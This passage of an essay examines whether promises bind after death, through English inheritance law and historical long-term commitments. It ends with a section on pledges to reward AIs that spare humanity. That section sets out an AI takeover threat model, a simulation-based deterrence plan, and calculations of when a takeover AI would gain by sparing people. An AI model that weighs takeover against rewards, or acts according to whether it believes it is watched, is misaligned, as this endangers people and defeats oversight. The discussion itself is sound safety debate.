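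The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Walker said that the assurance only had to be "clear enough", and that what counts as clear depends heavily on context. In the judgment, which some law reports list as *Thorner v Curtis and Others* (2009), Lord Hoffmann added that Peter need not have known which opportunities David was giving up, as long as David could reasonably take him to be giving a serious assurance. The relatives also objected that the farm was no longer the one Peter had been talking about, because he had bought and sold land since 1990. Lord Hoffmann saw no difficulty in giving David the farm as it stood at Peter's death, with its animals, equipment and bank balance. David had claimed the whole estate, but the trial judge had limited him to the farm and its business. In *The cost of settlement*, Tringham put the estate at £3 million and the legal costs at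 about £400,000.

Peter wanted David to have the farm, but Lord Hoffmann agreed with the Court of Appeal that this was irrelevant. If David had first learned of this wish after the funeral, he would have had no case. He won because Peter had led him to believe he would inherit the farm, and he had acted on that belief. This is close to Thomson's account of promising, with the added condition that the promisee must lose something. The relatives had promised David nothing, but like Mara's daughter, they could inherit only what the dead person had been free to leave.

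A court doesn't always order a promise to be carried out in full. In *Guest*, a son worked on his parents' farm on the understanding that he would inherit, then fell out with them. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2022), the Supreme Court let the parents, who were still alive, choose between putting the farm into trust for their children and paying the son compensation immediately, reduced because he would receive it early. Lord Briggs said the doctrine's purpose is to prevent, or compensate for, the unconscionability of going back on a promise that someone has relied on.

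### When the promisee is the one who has died

Tom's legal position was much weaker than David's. English courts enforce a promise as a contract only if the promisor got something in return or made the promise in a formal document called a deed, and Mara did neither.

If Tom had paid her, his executors could have sued her after his death. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a retired coal merchant handed his business to his nephew, who agreed to pay him a weekly sum for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After the merchant died, the nephew paid the widow once and stopped. She couldn't sue in her own right because she was not a party to the contract, but she sued as administrator of her husband's estate and won. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep paying, even though most of the judges thought the estate itself had lost almost nothing. This comes close to enforcing a promise for the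 dead man's sake. But the widow was alive and needed the money, and the judges would probably not have gone to the same trouble over a promise that benefited no living person.

A promisor who received property under a will can also be bound. Suppose Tom leaves Mara £20,000 in a will that says nothing about what she should do with it, because she has privately promised him to pass it on to a woman his family has never heard of. Wills become public, so this kind of arrangement suited people who wanted to provide for a lover or an illegitimate child without naming them. Lawyers call it a secret trust. In the Court of Appeal's *Lorenz v Caruana* (2025), the judges restated the principle that someone who takes a legacy on the faith of a promise must carry the promise out. The woman would have to prove that:

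1. Tom intended to create a trust, and was definite about the duty, the property and who should benefit.
2. He told Mara about it.
3. Mara accepted.

Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases* notes that silence can count as acceptance if the person knew of the trust and did not object. So Zaina's silence at Yvonne's bedside might have legally bound her if Yvonne had been leaving Zaina money to pass on to someone else.

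In the best-known case, *Ottaway v Norman* (1972), a man left his bungalow to his housekeeper, who had agreed to leave it to his son when she died. She left it to someone else. The judge decided that the son should have the bungalow, even though both the man and the housekeeper were dead. Her promise had limited what she could pass on, so whoever inherited the bungalow from her had to give it up.

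In *Re Snowden* (1979), by contrast, an elderly woman left the rest of her estate to her brother, trusting him to share it among the family as he thought right. He died six days after she did, leaving everything to his own son. The judge concluded that she had given her brother a moral obligation but had not meant a court to enforce it, so his son kept the money.

The timing of the promise also matters. If Mara first hears of Tom's plan from a letter found among his papers after his death, she can keep the £20,000, because she never agreed to anything while he could still have changed his will. The courts in effect distinguish promises made before a death from those made after it because, as the philosophers also argued, only the earlier kind could have affected what Tom did.

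This is hard to reconcile with the Wills Act 1837, which makes gifts on death depend on signatures and witnesses. The usual defence is that Parliament passed those rules to prevent fraud, and a legatee who broke such a promise and kept the money would be using the rules to commit fraud. *Secret Trusts* (2020) attributes another argument to a 1929 House of Lords judgment, that Parliament never meant the rules to apply to secret trusts. On either view, an English court would make Ross's B hand the dying man's property to C, provided C could prove the promise.

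None of these legal grounds applies to Mara's actual promise. Tom did not pay her for it, leave her money because of it or name anyone else who was to benefit. A court would dismiss a claim against her without considering whether she ought to have published the book.

### What makes a will binding

Someone who wants their wishes to bind other people after their death, without relying on anyone's promise, usually needs a will. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms to the government, sets out the current rules in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025). The will must be in writing, and the person making it, the testator, must intend it to have legal effect. The testator, or someone signing for them, must sign it in front of at least two witnesses, who must then sign it too. The testator must normally be at least 18 and have the mental capacity to make a will.

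The formalities are strict because nobody can ask the testator afterwards what happened. Decades may pass between the signing and the death, and the Law Commission points out that forgers are most often people close to the testator. This strictness also means that some sincere wishes fail. An English court couldn't treat Tom's typed, unsigned note to Mara as a will, even if everyone was certain that he meant it.

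A testator can revoke a will at any time, so a will isn't a promise, even to its beneficiaries. It is closer to a gift that takes effect at death. The Law Commission defends testamentary freedom, the freedom to choose who inherits one's property, as a valuable part of ownership. It also thinks people are usually the best judges of what their own families need. These reasons concern living owners and don't depend on whether a dead owner can be harmed.

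Family claims limit this freedom. Under the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975, a spouse or civil partner can ask a court for reasonable financial provision from the estate. Children and some other dependants can also apply, but only for what they need for their maintenance. In *Ilott v The Blue Cross* (2017), a mother had left almost all of her £486,000 estate to animal charities and written a letter explaining why she was excluding her estranged daughter. The Supreme Court upheld an award of £50,000 to the daughter, far less than she wanted.

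Sinclair Gibson, a London law firm, contrasts the freedom English law gives people to choose their heirs with forced heirship in other countries, where a fixed share of an estate must go to certain relatives regardless of the will. Most American states guarantee a surviving spouse a share, often about a third, but let parents leave adult children nothing.

### Burial instructions

In England, people's wishes about their own bodies have less legal force than their wishes about their bank accounts. In *Williams v Williams* (1882), a man directed his executors to give his body to a Miss Williams, and asked her in a letter to burn it, put the ashes in a particular Wedgwood vase and claim her expenses from the estate. The executors buried him instead. Miss Williams had the body dug up, sent it to Milan for cremation and put the ashes in a vase. Mr Justice Kay refused her claim for expenses, reasoning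 that there is no property in a corpse, so nobody can dispose of one by will.

In *University Hospital Lewisham NHS Trust v Hamuth & Ors* (2006), the High Court confirmed that an executor generally has the right to arrange the funeral, but that the dead person's own directions are not enforceable. A man's will said that he wanted to be cremated and named a nurse from his care home as executor and main beneficiary. His cousins disputed the will and wanted to bury him in the family plot. Mr Justice Hart couldn't quickly settle who the executor was, so he left the decision to the hospital holding the body, which planned to let the family bury him.

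Executors who ignore a request for cremation break no law, but judges do give the dead person's wishes some weight when relatives disagree. Pawlowski (2026) reviews these disputes in *Funeral Arrangements and Family Wishes*. In one from 2016, the judge released a man's body for burial beside his mother in Jamaica, as he and much of his family had wanted. *Patel v Patel* (2025) concerned a Hindu widower who had lived in Britain for seventy years. His son said his father wanted to be cremated and have his ashes scattered in England, while his daughter said he wanted to be buried in India. The judge couldn't establish who was right and ordered cremation. He said he would have done the same even if the father had wanted burial in India, partly because the wider family's needs "are the needs of the living".

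This is the clearest case of a court putting the living first, but it does not support a moral conclusion. The judge had to get a body out of a mortuary and spare a grieving family further delay. A daughter who had promised her father a burial in India would have had a reason to arrange one, but the court did not need to consider that reason. American judges have instead put the dead person's wishes before everybody else's, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Funeral and Burial Instructions*. English law may move in that direction. The Law Commission began reviewing whether such wishes should be binding in March 2026, and a draft Bill is due in mid-2028, according to the project page for its *Rights and obligations relating to funerary methods, funerals and remains*.

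### The 2025 report on wills

The Law Commission published *Modernising Wills Law* on 16 May 2025, with a draft Bill to replace the 1837 Act. Its most important proposal for sincere wishes that fail the formal rules is a dispensing power, which would let a judge treat an unsigned note, a video or an electronic file as a valid will if it showed the person's clear and genuine intentions and those intentions had not changed by the time of death. Tom's typed note might then count as a will. Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have similar powers, and the Law Commission understands that they have not caused a disproportionate rise in litigation.

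The report also recommends allowing electronic wills and lowering the minimum age for making a will to 16. It would abolish the rule that marriage cancels an earlier will. Most people don't know about that rule, and it lets someone marry a confused elderly person and inherit most of the estate. The report would also let a judge infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The person relying on the will would then have to show that the testator acted freely.

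None of this is law yet, and the Victorian rules still apply. The Gazette's *The Law Commission publishes recommendations to reform the law of wills* gives the agreed timetable, under which ministers should have responded in full within a year. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records the justice minister Sarah Sackman telling the House of Commons in June 2026 that the government would respond "in due course". Rose (2026), in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, reports that there was still no formal response by 25 November 2026, although Sackman had told a House of Lords committee that work was "actively progressing".

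### How long can the dead control property?

Jefferson wanted a nation's debts to expire after 19 years. English judges had already limited how long private owners could tie up their property, through the rule against perpetuities. The rule sets a deadline by which it must become certain who is entitled to the property, but it doesn't limit how long a trust may last.

Under the old common law, the deadline was 21 years after the death of a relevant person who was alive when the gift took effect. Suppose Edith died in 1950 and left a house in trust for the first of her descendants to publish a novel. The gift was void from the start, even if a grandson published a novel in 1955, because the first novelist might have been a great-grandchild writing in 2040. Edith's solicitor could have saved the gift by limiting it to novels published within 21 years of the death of her last surviving child.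 If that child died on 10 May 1990, the family would have had until 10 May 2011.

The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 replaced this with a single period of 125 years for wills made since 6 April 2010. The trustees can also wait to see what happens, so a remote possibility no longer defeats the gift. If Edith had signed her will in 2020 and died on 1 June 2026, her descendants would have until 1 June 2151 to produce a novel. In the United States, some states go much further. South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983, and Florida now allows 1,000 years for new trusts, so a family there could be following instructions left thirty or forty generations earlier.

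A gift for a non-charitable purpose, rather than for particular people, can also fail because no one has the standing to make the trustees carry it out. Ott's question about whom Mara would owe therefore has a legal counterpart. George Bernard Shaw left money in his will to develop a new English alphabet of at least forty letters. In 1957 a judge decided that the purpose wasn't charitable and that the trust failed for this reason. The parties later reached a settlement that paid for an alphabet. English judges allow a few exceptions, such as trusts for looking after a grave or a pet, but usually for no more than 21 years.

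Charitable trusts avoid both problems because the Attorney General can enforce them on behalf of the public, and they can last for ever once the charity has the property. The law allows this because the public benefits. A donor can therefore have trustees run a school in his name for ever, even though he couldn't make them maintain his statue for that long. This is why long-term bequests like Benjamin Franklin's have usually taken a charitable form.

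### When a charitable purpose stops working

A charitable trust that lasts for ever can outlive its purpose, such as ransoming sailors from pirates who no longer operate or treating a disease that no longer exists. The court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can then redirect the money under a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". If a gift in a will fails before it takes effect, they can usually redirect it only if the donor had a general intention to benefit charity. Otherwise the money goes back to the estate.

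Yvonne's trust for research into caffeine and disease is probably charitable if the researchers publish their results. Zaina thinks its money could do more good elsewhere, but that alone isn't a ground for cy-près. Under the Charities Act 2011, she would need to show, for example, that nobody could now carry out the purpose or that it was no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. Conclusive proof that caffeine is harmless might be enough. Whoever redirected the fund would then have to consider the spirit of Yvonne's gift, how close the new purpose was to the old one, and current social and economic conditions. Research into the illness that killed her would again be an obvious choice.

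An American court had to decide whether a much larger gift could be redirected to places where it would do more good. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left shares worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. An oil company bought the business that had issued the shares, and the fund grew to several hundred million dollars. The foundation in charge asked permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen so much money for so rich a place. In 1986 a Californian judge refused because Buck had chosen Marin and the money could still be spent there. The judge held that her gift should not be changed just because it would do more good in other counties.

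## Have promises been kept after everyone who made them died?

Beryl Buck had been dead for only eleven years when a Californian judge held her foundation to her terms in 1986. Over a century or two, the officials and trustees who first took on a commitment also die, and people who never met them decide whether to honour it. A few commitments that old are well documented, and successors kept some of them exactly, altered others and broke the rest.

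### Franklin's bequests

Two friends lent Benjamin Franklin the money to set up as a printer, and he wanted to do the same for other young tradesmen after his death. In a codicil to his will, which Vierling (1923) prints in *The Franklin Trust*, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend it at 5 per cent to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Money growing at 5 per cent a year multiplies about 131 times in a century, so Franklin expected each city to have £131,000 after a hundred years. Each would spend £100,000 on public works and go on lending the other £31,000. He expected that remainder to grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century, when the city and its state would divide it.

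Franklin admitted that this might be "a vain Fancy", and he let either city refuse. He died in April 1790, and a few weeks later the people of Boston voted to accept. They took on the commitment when he was already dead, as Mara would have done at the headstone, but they also took his money.

Boston made its first loan in May 1791 and its last to a married apprentice in about 1886, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). By the 1880s few young men served apprenticeships. An unsuccessful lawsuit by Franklin's heirs delayed the division due in 1891. The court puts the sum for public works at $322,490.20, while Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* gives $329,300.48. The city treasurer then held the money for years, partly because nobody was sure who Franklin's managers were. He had chosen the ministers of three churches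 and the selectmen, who governed the town, but Boston had replaced its selectmen with aldermen in 1822. In 1903 the court decided that the aldermen were not the selectmen's successors for this purpose, and it later appointed nine new managers. The money paid for a trade school, which opened in 1908.

In 1958 the state legislature tried to end the trust early and give the rest of the money to the school. The court refused in 1960, saying that even if the loans had become useless, Franklin had also meant to make a gift to the city and the state after two hundred years. The trust ended on 30 June 1991 with $4,646,613.48. *Bicentennial* (2014) takes nearly the same figure from accounts for 1989, so the final total may have been a little higher. Nealon (1993) reported that the managers had recently been lending to medical students. The court ruled in 1993 that the city and state could decide how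 to spend the money. According to a note added to Nealon's report, the legislature then gave it to the school after all.

Philadelphia did worse. *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reproduces an old complaint that the fund's managers there had let many borrowers' bonds become worthless by not pursuing the guarantors in time. The city's fund held about $2 million when Butterfield (1990) wrote *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*. Philadelphia first planned to spend its share on a concert by Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a committee recommended grants for school leavers learning a trade. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Ben Franklin's Bequest Helps Students Pay for College* that Pennsylvania divided its share, about $1.7 million, between a science museum and community foundations.

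Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the two funds' combined $6.5 million with Franklin's forecast of $36 million, and faults both cities for not keeping the money on loan to tradesmen. Vierling calculated that Boston's fund grew by about 4.5 per cent a year in the first century. The $102,083 left after the division grew by about 4 per cent a year after that. Because growth was slightly slower than Franklin had forecast, Boston had roughly a quarter of the predicted sum after two hundred years. Both cities kept some of his money invested for two centuries, and it paid for much of what he wanted, but they were much less faithful about the loans, which he cared about most.

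### A bond and a pension

In 1648 a Dutch water board, Lekdijk Bovendams, borrowed 1,000 guilders to maintain a dike and promised to pay interest forever. Yale University bought the bond in 2003 as a historical object, and in 2015 a curator, Timothy Young, went to the Netherlands to collect twelve years' interest. *Yale's Dutch water bond* (Environment, Law, and History, 2015) reports that the board's legal successor, Stichtse Rijnlanden, paid €136.20.

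The interest is €11.35 a year. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Long-term investment* gives the rate as 5 per cent, but 1,000 guilders converts to about €454, and €11.35 is only 2.5 per cent of that. Somebody apparently halved the rate, so even this famous example of a kept promise may involve a change of terms. Inflation has reduced the value of the payments far more. A year's interest is now enough for one lunch, though a craftsman in 1648 might have needed about three years to earn the original 1,000 guilders.

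The United States paid its last Civil War pension in 2020, 155 years after the war ended and long after every member of the Congress that set up the pensions in 1862 had died. It went to Irene Triplett, whose father, Mose, had deserted from the Confederate army and joined the Union side. He was 83 when she was born. As the disabled child of a veteran, she received $73.13 a month until she died on 31 May 2020. The pensions were a looser commitment than the bond, because Congress rewrote the pension laws many times, and the Supreme Court remarked in 1934 that such pensions were gratuities Congress could withdraw.

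### One treaty, kept and broken

In November 1794 the United States signed a peace treaty at Canandaigua, New York, with the Haudenosaunee, an alliance of six Native American nations. The treaty acknowledged their right to their lands and promised them goods worth $4,500 every year. Smithsonian magazine's *Illuminating the Treaties That Have Governed U.S.-Indian Relationships* reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs still sends cloth each July to every nation except the Mohawks, whose leaders, in the government's view, were not at the signing.

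The treaty fixed the sum, and nobody has adjusted it for rising prices or a growing population. Time's *Cash & Calico* reported that in the 147th year each person received three yards of calico, down from five the year before. The Seneca Nation, one of the six, was offering its members one yard each from April 2025. The Oneida took cash, and Oneida Nation's *Treaty of 1794 and Annuities* (2016) quotes one of their leaders, Oscar Archiquette, complaining that collecting the money cost more than the 50 cents each person was due. The government began posting cheques in about 1936.

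The United States has therefore done what it said it would, though the goods have lost nearly all their value. Sid Hill, chief of the Onondaga Nation, told Smithsonian magazine that his elders wouldn't have cared if the cloth shrank to the size of a postage stamp, because its arrival meant the treaty was still in force. Young collected Yale's few euros of interest for a similar reason. According to *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age*, this kept the bond in working order.

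The federal government did not keep its promise about the land. In the 1950s it planned the Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania, whose reservoir would flood Seneca land in New York. The Seneca asked President Kennedy to stop it. He replied in *Letter to the President of the Seneca Nation of Indians* (The American Presidency Project, 1961) that he understood their feelings but could not halt construction. *Second Look at Kinzua* includes contemporary reports that the lake would cover 9,000 acres and displace some 550 Native Americans. Congress later voted the Seneca about $15 million for compensation and resettlement, and the government kept sending the cloth each year.

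The two promises allow something close to a controlled comparison, because the same government made both to the same nations in the same document. Its successors kept the promise that cost $4,500 a year but broke the other, which would have prevented them from building a dam.

The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 was broken sooner. It reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux, and required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men before they gave up any of the land. After prospectors found gold there, Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. Many of the people who made the treaty were still alive, so this breach is little evidence of whether promises weaken when their makers die. The Supreme Court's 1980 ruling is more relevant. It upheld an award of $17.1 million for the land plus 5 per cent interest a year since 1877, which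 came to about $105 million. Nobody who had voted for the seizure was alive, but the court still held the United States liable for it. The Sioux have refused the money, now well over $1 billion with later interest, because they want the land back.

### A repudiated debt and a relocated museum

In February 1918 the new Bolshevik government cancelled the loans taken out by the tsars and by the Provisional Government that briefly replaced them. Revolutionaries in St Petersburg had warned lenders in December 1905 that they would not repay the tsar's debts, which is roughly the notice Jefferson wanted France to give. Investors went on lending, and many French families lost their savings. But the Soviet Union reached a settlement with Britain in 1986, and Russia agreed in 1996 to pay France $400 million, a small part of what the bondholders claimed. By then almost everyone who had arranged the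 loans or bought the original bonds was dead.

Albert Barnes, who had made a fortune from an antiseptic, set up a foundation in 1922 to teach art from his collection in Merion, outside Philadelphia. His terms required the pictures to stay exactly where they were when he died in 1951. By the late 1990s the foundation was running out of money. Donors had offered to help raise $150 million, and the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court to let them move the collection to the centre of Philadelphia. The judge agreed in 2004, and the new gallery opened in 2012 with the pictures hung as Barnes had arranged them, in copies of the old rooms.

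### What the kept promises had in common

Five features might help explain why successors kept some of these commitments: a lasting institution, money set aside in advance, a living person or body with a claim, a low cost to the payer, and an outsider able to enforce the terms.

| Commitment | Outcome | Lasting institution | Money set aside | Living claimant | Low cost | Outside enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
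| Franklin's bequests | Kept in part | Yes | Yes | Yes for the final sums, hardly for the loans | Yes | Yes, the courts |
| Canandaigua cloth | Kept, at a fraction of its value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Dutch bond | Kept, apparently at a lower rate | Yes, through a successor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the courts |
| Civil War pension | Kept | Yes | No | Yes | Only in later years | No |
| Seneca land | Broken, with compensation | Yes | No | Yes | No | Weak |
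| Black Hills | Broken, with money awarded | Yes | No | Yes | No | For money, not land |
| Russian loans | Repudiated, partly settled | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Weak |
| Barnes's gallery | Altered | Yes | Yes, but it ran short | Few | No | Yes, but it allowed the change |

The kept and broken promises in the table differ most clearly in how burdensome they were to keep. All four kept promises had an institution that lasted and somebody alive to collect. But so did the United States' broken promises to the Seneca and the Sioux, so these features did not protect a promise that had become burdensome.

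The pensions are the main exception. Congress kept paying them in the 1890s, even though they took more than a third of federal spending. There were nearly a million pensioners by then, and most of the veterans among them could vote. The Seneca had a signed treaty but very few votes. Living claimants seem to matter more when they can punish those who refuse them.

Franklin's terms may also have been more likely to survive when someone stood to gain from enforcing them. Boston and Massachusetts each expected a share of the money in 1991, and their lawyers opposed the school's claim to it. No particular young craftsman could expect a loan, so nobody had much reason to sue when the lending stopped. The decline of apprenticeship would probably have ended the original scheme anyway, but the managers could still have lent to other young people starting a trade.

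Setting money aside mattered less than one might expect. Of the four, only Franklin had done so, and his fund attracted people with other plans for it, including his own heirs. It did spare later taxpayers from having to find the money. Outside enforcement also had mixed results. Judges protected Franklin's timetable but released Barnes's trustees from his terms.

Routine may also help explain why promises are kept, though its effect is harder to tabulate. ICT's *Treaty of Canandaigua Remains a Powerful Symbol of Native Sovereignty* describes an official in the Bureau's North Carolina office who arranges the shipment of muslin and then returns to her other work. Someone in her position doesn't have to ask each year whether she owes anything to the signatories of 1794, whereas anyone who decided to stop the shipments would have to defend that decision.

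### How far the record can be trusted

These eight cases can't show how often people keep very old promises. All eight are famous, most of them because they lasted so long or ended so badly. Yale's bond is one of five from the water board known to exist. If the board sold 500, the five survivors would show only that it treated five holders well. The other 495 might have been repaid in full, lost in a fire or dishonoured, and we couldn't tell which from their absence.

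Broken promises also leave records when the victims have lawyers or a nation to remember them, as the Sioux did. The commitments least likely to leave a record are those that lapsed quietly because the claimants died out or never knew they had a claim. Private promises like Mara's are nearly all of this kind. The surviving evidence is therefore mostly about governments, charities and other bodies with archives, and we can learn very little from it about what children do with a note they find in a parent's cupboard.

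As with Tom's book, whether a promise was kept doesn't show whether there was a duty to keep it. The water board may have enjoyed the publicity, and the United States would gain very little by insulting several nations to save $4,500. Writing about Kinzua in 1959, Theodore Hetzel accepted that the United States could legally break every treaty it had ever made, but thought it would be unethical to do so.

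## Would pledges to reward AIs that spare humanity bind anyone after the pledgers die?

The oldest of those eight commitments, the Dutch water board's bond, has lasted less than four centuries. Some people who fear an AI takeover have offered rewards that might not fall due for a million years, to recipients that don't exist yet. In a takeover, an AI whose goals conflict with ours would gain control of the world and kill people because they are in its way. The pledgers hope to give such an AI a reason to spare us by promising that somebody in the far future will reward the AIs that do.

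### How the simulation pledge would work

The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that people might deter a hostile AI by making it doubt whether its world was real. On a blog about the proposal, whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson explained that the AI would have to think it might be living in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of ours, who would reward or punish it according to how it treated us. He admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such an argument, but he thought an AI might.

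In 2024 Matolcsi published a more detailed version that relies on rewards and avoids threats. It has five steps:

1. A human civilization builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, that shares its values. The civilization then spreads across a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are so good that a newly powerful AI inside one can't tell it from reality.
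3. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.
4. To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
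5. If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to go on running on.

The plan is meant to influence AIs in real worlds. Such an AI might read about the plan, realize that it could be in a simulation, and decide that giving up one planet is worth a good chance of getting ten. Matolcsi's title describes this as bamboozling the AI, but he says there is no trick. People in worlds where things went well would give up resources so that people in worlds where things went badly could survive.

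Matolcsi also said he would personally give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, with a deduction for anyone it killed while taking over. He would still give two if some human population survived in freedom. He would add another ten for improvements to Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't really mind.

### What the AI would have to believe

Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that it is in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability that it will receive the reward if it is in one and behaves as required. If it spares people and is simulated, it gains ten planets with probability q. If it spares people and its world is real, it loses the use of one planet, Earth. Sparing people therefore pays if

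10pq > 1 − p.

| Probability that the AI is simulated (p) | Probability of payment must exceed (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1/11 or less | No probability is high enough |

An AI that thinks there is a 50% chance it is in a simulation needs to see only a little more than a 10% chance of being rewarded for sparing humanity to be worthwhile. If it puts the chance of being in a simulation at 20%, the chance of reward has to be a little more than 40%.

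The formula assumes that the AI wants planets and values a tenth planet as much as the first. An AI that only wanted to survive, or to finish some limited task, would be easier to persuade, because one extra planet would be worth little to it. The formula also assumes that a planet outside the simulation is worth as much to the AI as one in its own world, and that the computer it gets for refusing is worth nothing.

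An AI that spared humanity might give up more than one planet. If it would otherwise use Earth as its first factory, leaving people alive would slow its expansion, and some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. If p were 0.5 and q were 0.1, the reward to each AI would have to be more than ten times that loss, or over one ten-millionth of the reachable universe.

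People also disagree about how high p could be. Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations, in which AIs like its younger self got their way without sparing anyone. Matolcsi answered that simulations take few resources compared with the rewards, and that such an AI would have to beat the offer of humans who were willing to give up far more than one planet to save Earth.

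Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to help everyone else. If survival depended on 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, there would be about 38 billion trillion failures for every success, and a survivor who gave away everything could not secure even one star for each failure. Matolcsi thought the odds were much better than that. Soares later conceded that AIs should be willing to accept such offers if the simulations were convincing enough.

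Even p depends partly on whether later people keep the pledgers' promises. Suppose that out of 100 civilizations like ours, 80 lose to an AI and 20 survive. If each survivor simulates four takeovers, there are 80 simulated AIs and 80 real ones, and p is 0.5. If only five survivors run their simulations, there are 20 simulated AIs, and p falls to 0.2. That drop raises the required q from 0.1 to 0.4, even if the five hand over every planet they promised. The five could make up for the other fifteen by running sixteen simulations each.

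Neither probability measures a duty. An AI might put q at 0.9 because it expects our descendants to be generous even if they owe it nothing, or at 0.05 because it expects them to be selfish even if they are obliged to pay. A sound argument that successors inherit promises would raise q only if those successors were likely to hear it, accept it and act on it.

### Can people commit their later selves?

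Matolcsi suspects that he may not want to keep his side of the deal. In 2024 he was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, so giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent it seemed obviously worthwhile. If he and his friends survive, that fear will be gone. A million years later he would have to give up "10 juicy planets" to help people in other worlds, and he might think there were better uses for them. He wanted to make a commitment in advance that would override that later judgment.

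Several commenters on LessWrong, the forum where he had posted the plan, questioned this. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, thought people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once the danger had passed, and to carrying out the plan if it still seemed good. Shlegeris was wary of acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do, and saw no need for strong commitments in such a risky area.

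Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, doubted that anyone could make the commitment, because nothing we do today would bind the people we become. If he is right, the plan is much weaker, since nobody knows whether those people will carry it out. Dai described Matolcsi's pledge as "essentially just one agent yelling at another agent", and compared it to a child's vow to spend any fortune he later made on comic books and action figures, which he would ignore as an adult.

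Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't literally bind himself, but he thought the comparison supported him if the numbers were right. A child who solemnly committed one hundred-millionth of his future wealth to action figures would usually keep his word, since even if he grew up to have £50 million, it would cost him only 50p.

Dai gave two reasons why the future might be different. First, the grown man might pay because he wondered whether he owed something to the child he had been, but people in the far future probably won't think that way. Second, a small fraction of their wealth matters little to rich people now because they run out of good ways to spend money. A civilization that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives would never run out of uses for its resources, so giving up one hundred-millionth of them would mean giving up one hundred-millionth of what it most wanted.

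Dai's second reason is the better one, because the child in the comparison made a resolution, not a promise to somebody else. As Hobbes would have said, he can release himself from it. If he had promised the action figures to a friend in return for a bicycle, he couldn't dismiss the promise so easily at forty. Matolcsi's pledge is likewise a promise to someone else if an AI can be the other party. Dai's doubt about whether anyone will pay would remain.

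Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought a commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions. Greenblatt also guessed that one hundred-millionth of the available resources should be enough to keep people alive. Many civilizations, human or alien, might give up that much out of kindness, or as a kind of insurance against having been the unlucky ones. If Greenblatt is right, q could be high even though nobody has promised anything.

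Nelson had anticipated both sides of this argument in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a post on the same blog that lists ways endorsing the plan today might make no difference. People might lose the desire to follow through, as Dai expects. Or a friendly AI might carry out the plan even if people opposed it by then, which would make their earlier endorsement unnecessary.

Another risk on the list is that people may fulfill a vague promise in some trivial and convenient way. Nelson's "Open Promise" of 2007 was deliberately vague. Those who made it would later ask an AI which promise would have been best for them to make, and then keep that one, provided it took no more than about one hundred-thousandth of their resources. Shlegeris's commitment to think carefully could be abused in the same way, since someone could think for only an afternoon and decide to keep the planets.

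Alexey Turchin, who discussed Nelson's idea in *Message to Any Future AI*, replied to Dai that an AI wouldn't know what future people would do either, so it would put the chance of payment at 0.5 and accept the deal. By the formula, 0.5 is enough whenever p is above one in six. But not knowing whether something will happen is a poor reason to put its probability at a half. For example, you may have no idea whether a stranger will leave you a house, but the chance is far below a half.

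### From later selves to successors

The dispute so far concerns what Matolcsi will do if he is still alive, which is the only case his pledge covers. If he dies first, the pledge lapses and his heirs inherit no obligation. Suppose another pledger, Ines, promises that her successors will run the simulations and reward the AIs whether or not she is alive. She dies in 2070. A million years later, a civilization that includes her descendants has planets to spare.

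Dai's doubts are stronger in this case. If Ines had lived, she would have remembered being afraid and might have been ashamed to go back on her word. Her descendants were never afraid of the AI and never gave their word. She can remind them only through whatever she wrote down, and they are likely to feel little affection for an ancestor who lived a million years before them.

Ines is the promisor, and whichever civilization runs the simulations provides the reward. The promisee is harder to identify. Ines most wants to influence the AI that might take over her own world, but that AI can never receive the reward, because the offer is only to AIs in simulations. If it is real and spares people, it gets nothing, but nobody has broken a promise to it, just as an honest lottery breaks no promise to someone who buys a losing ticket.

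The AIs that can receive the reward are the simulated ones, which won't exist until long after Ines dies. Tom no longer existed when Mara was due to keep her promise to him, but a simulated AI will exist when its reward is due. It can then complain, forgive the simulators for withholding the reward, or tell them to keep the planets. The puzzles about harming or wronging someone who no longer exists therefore don't arise.

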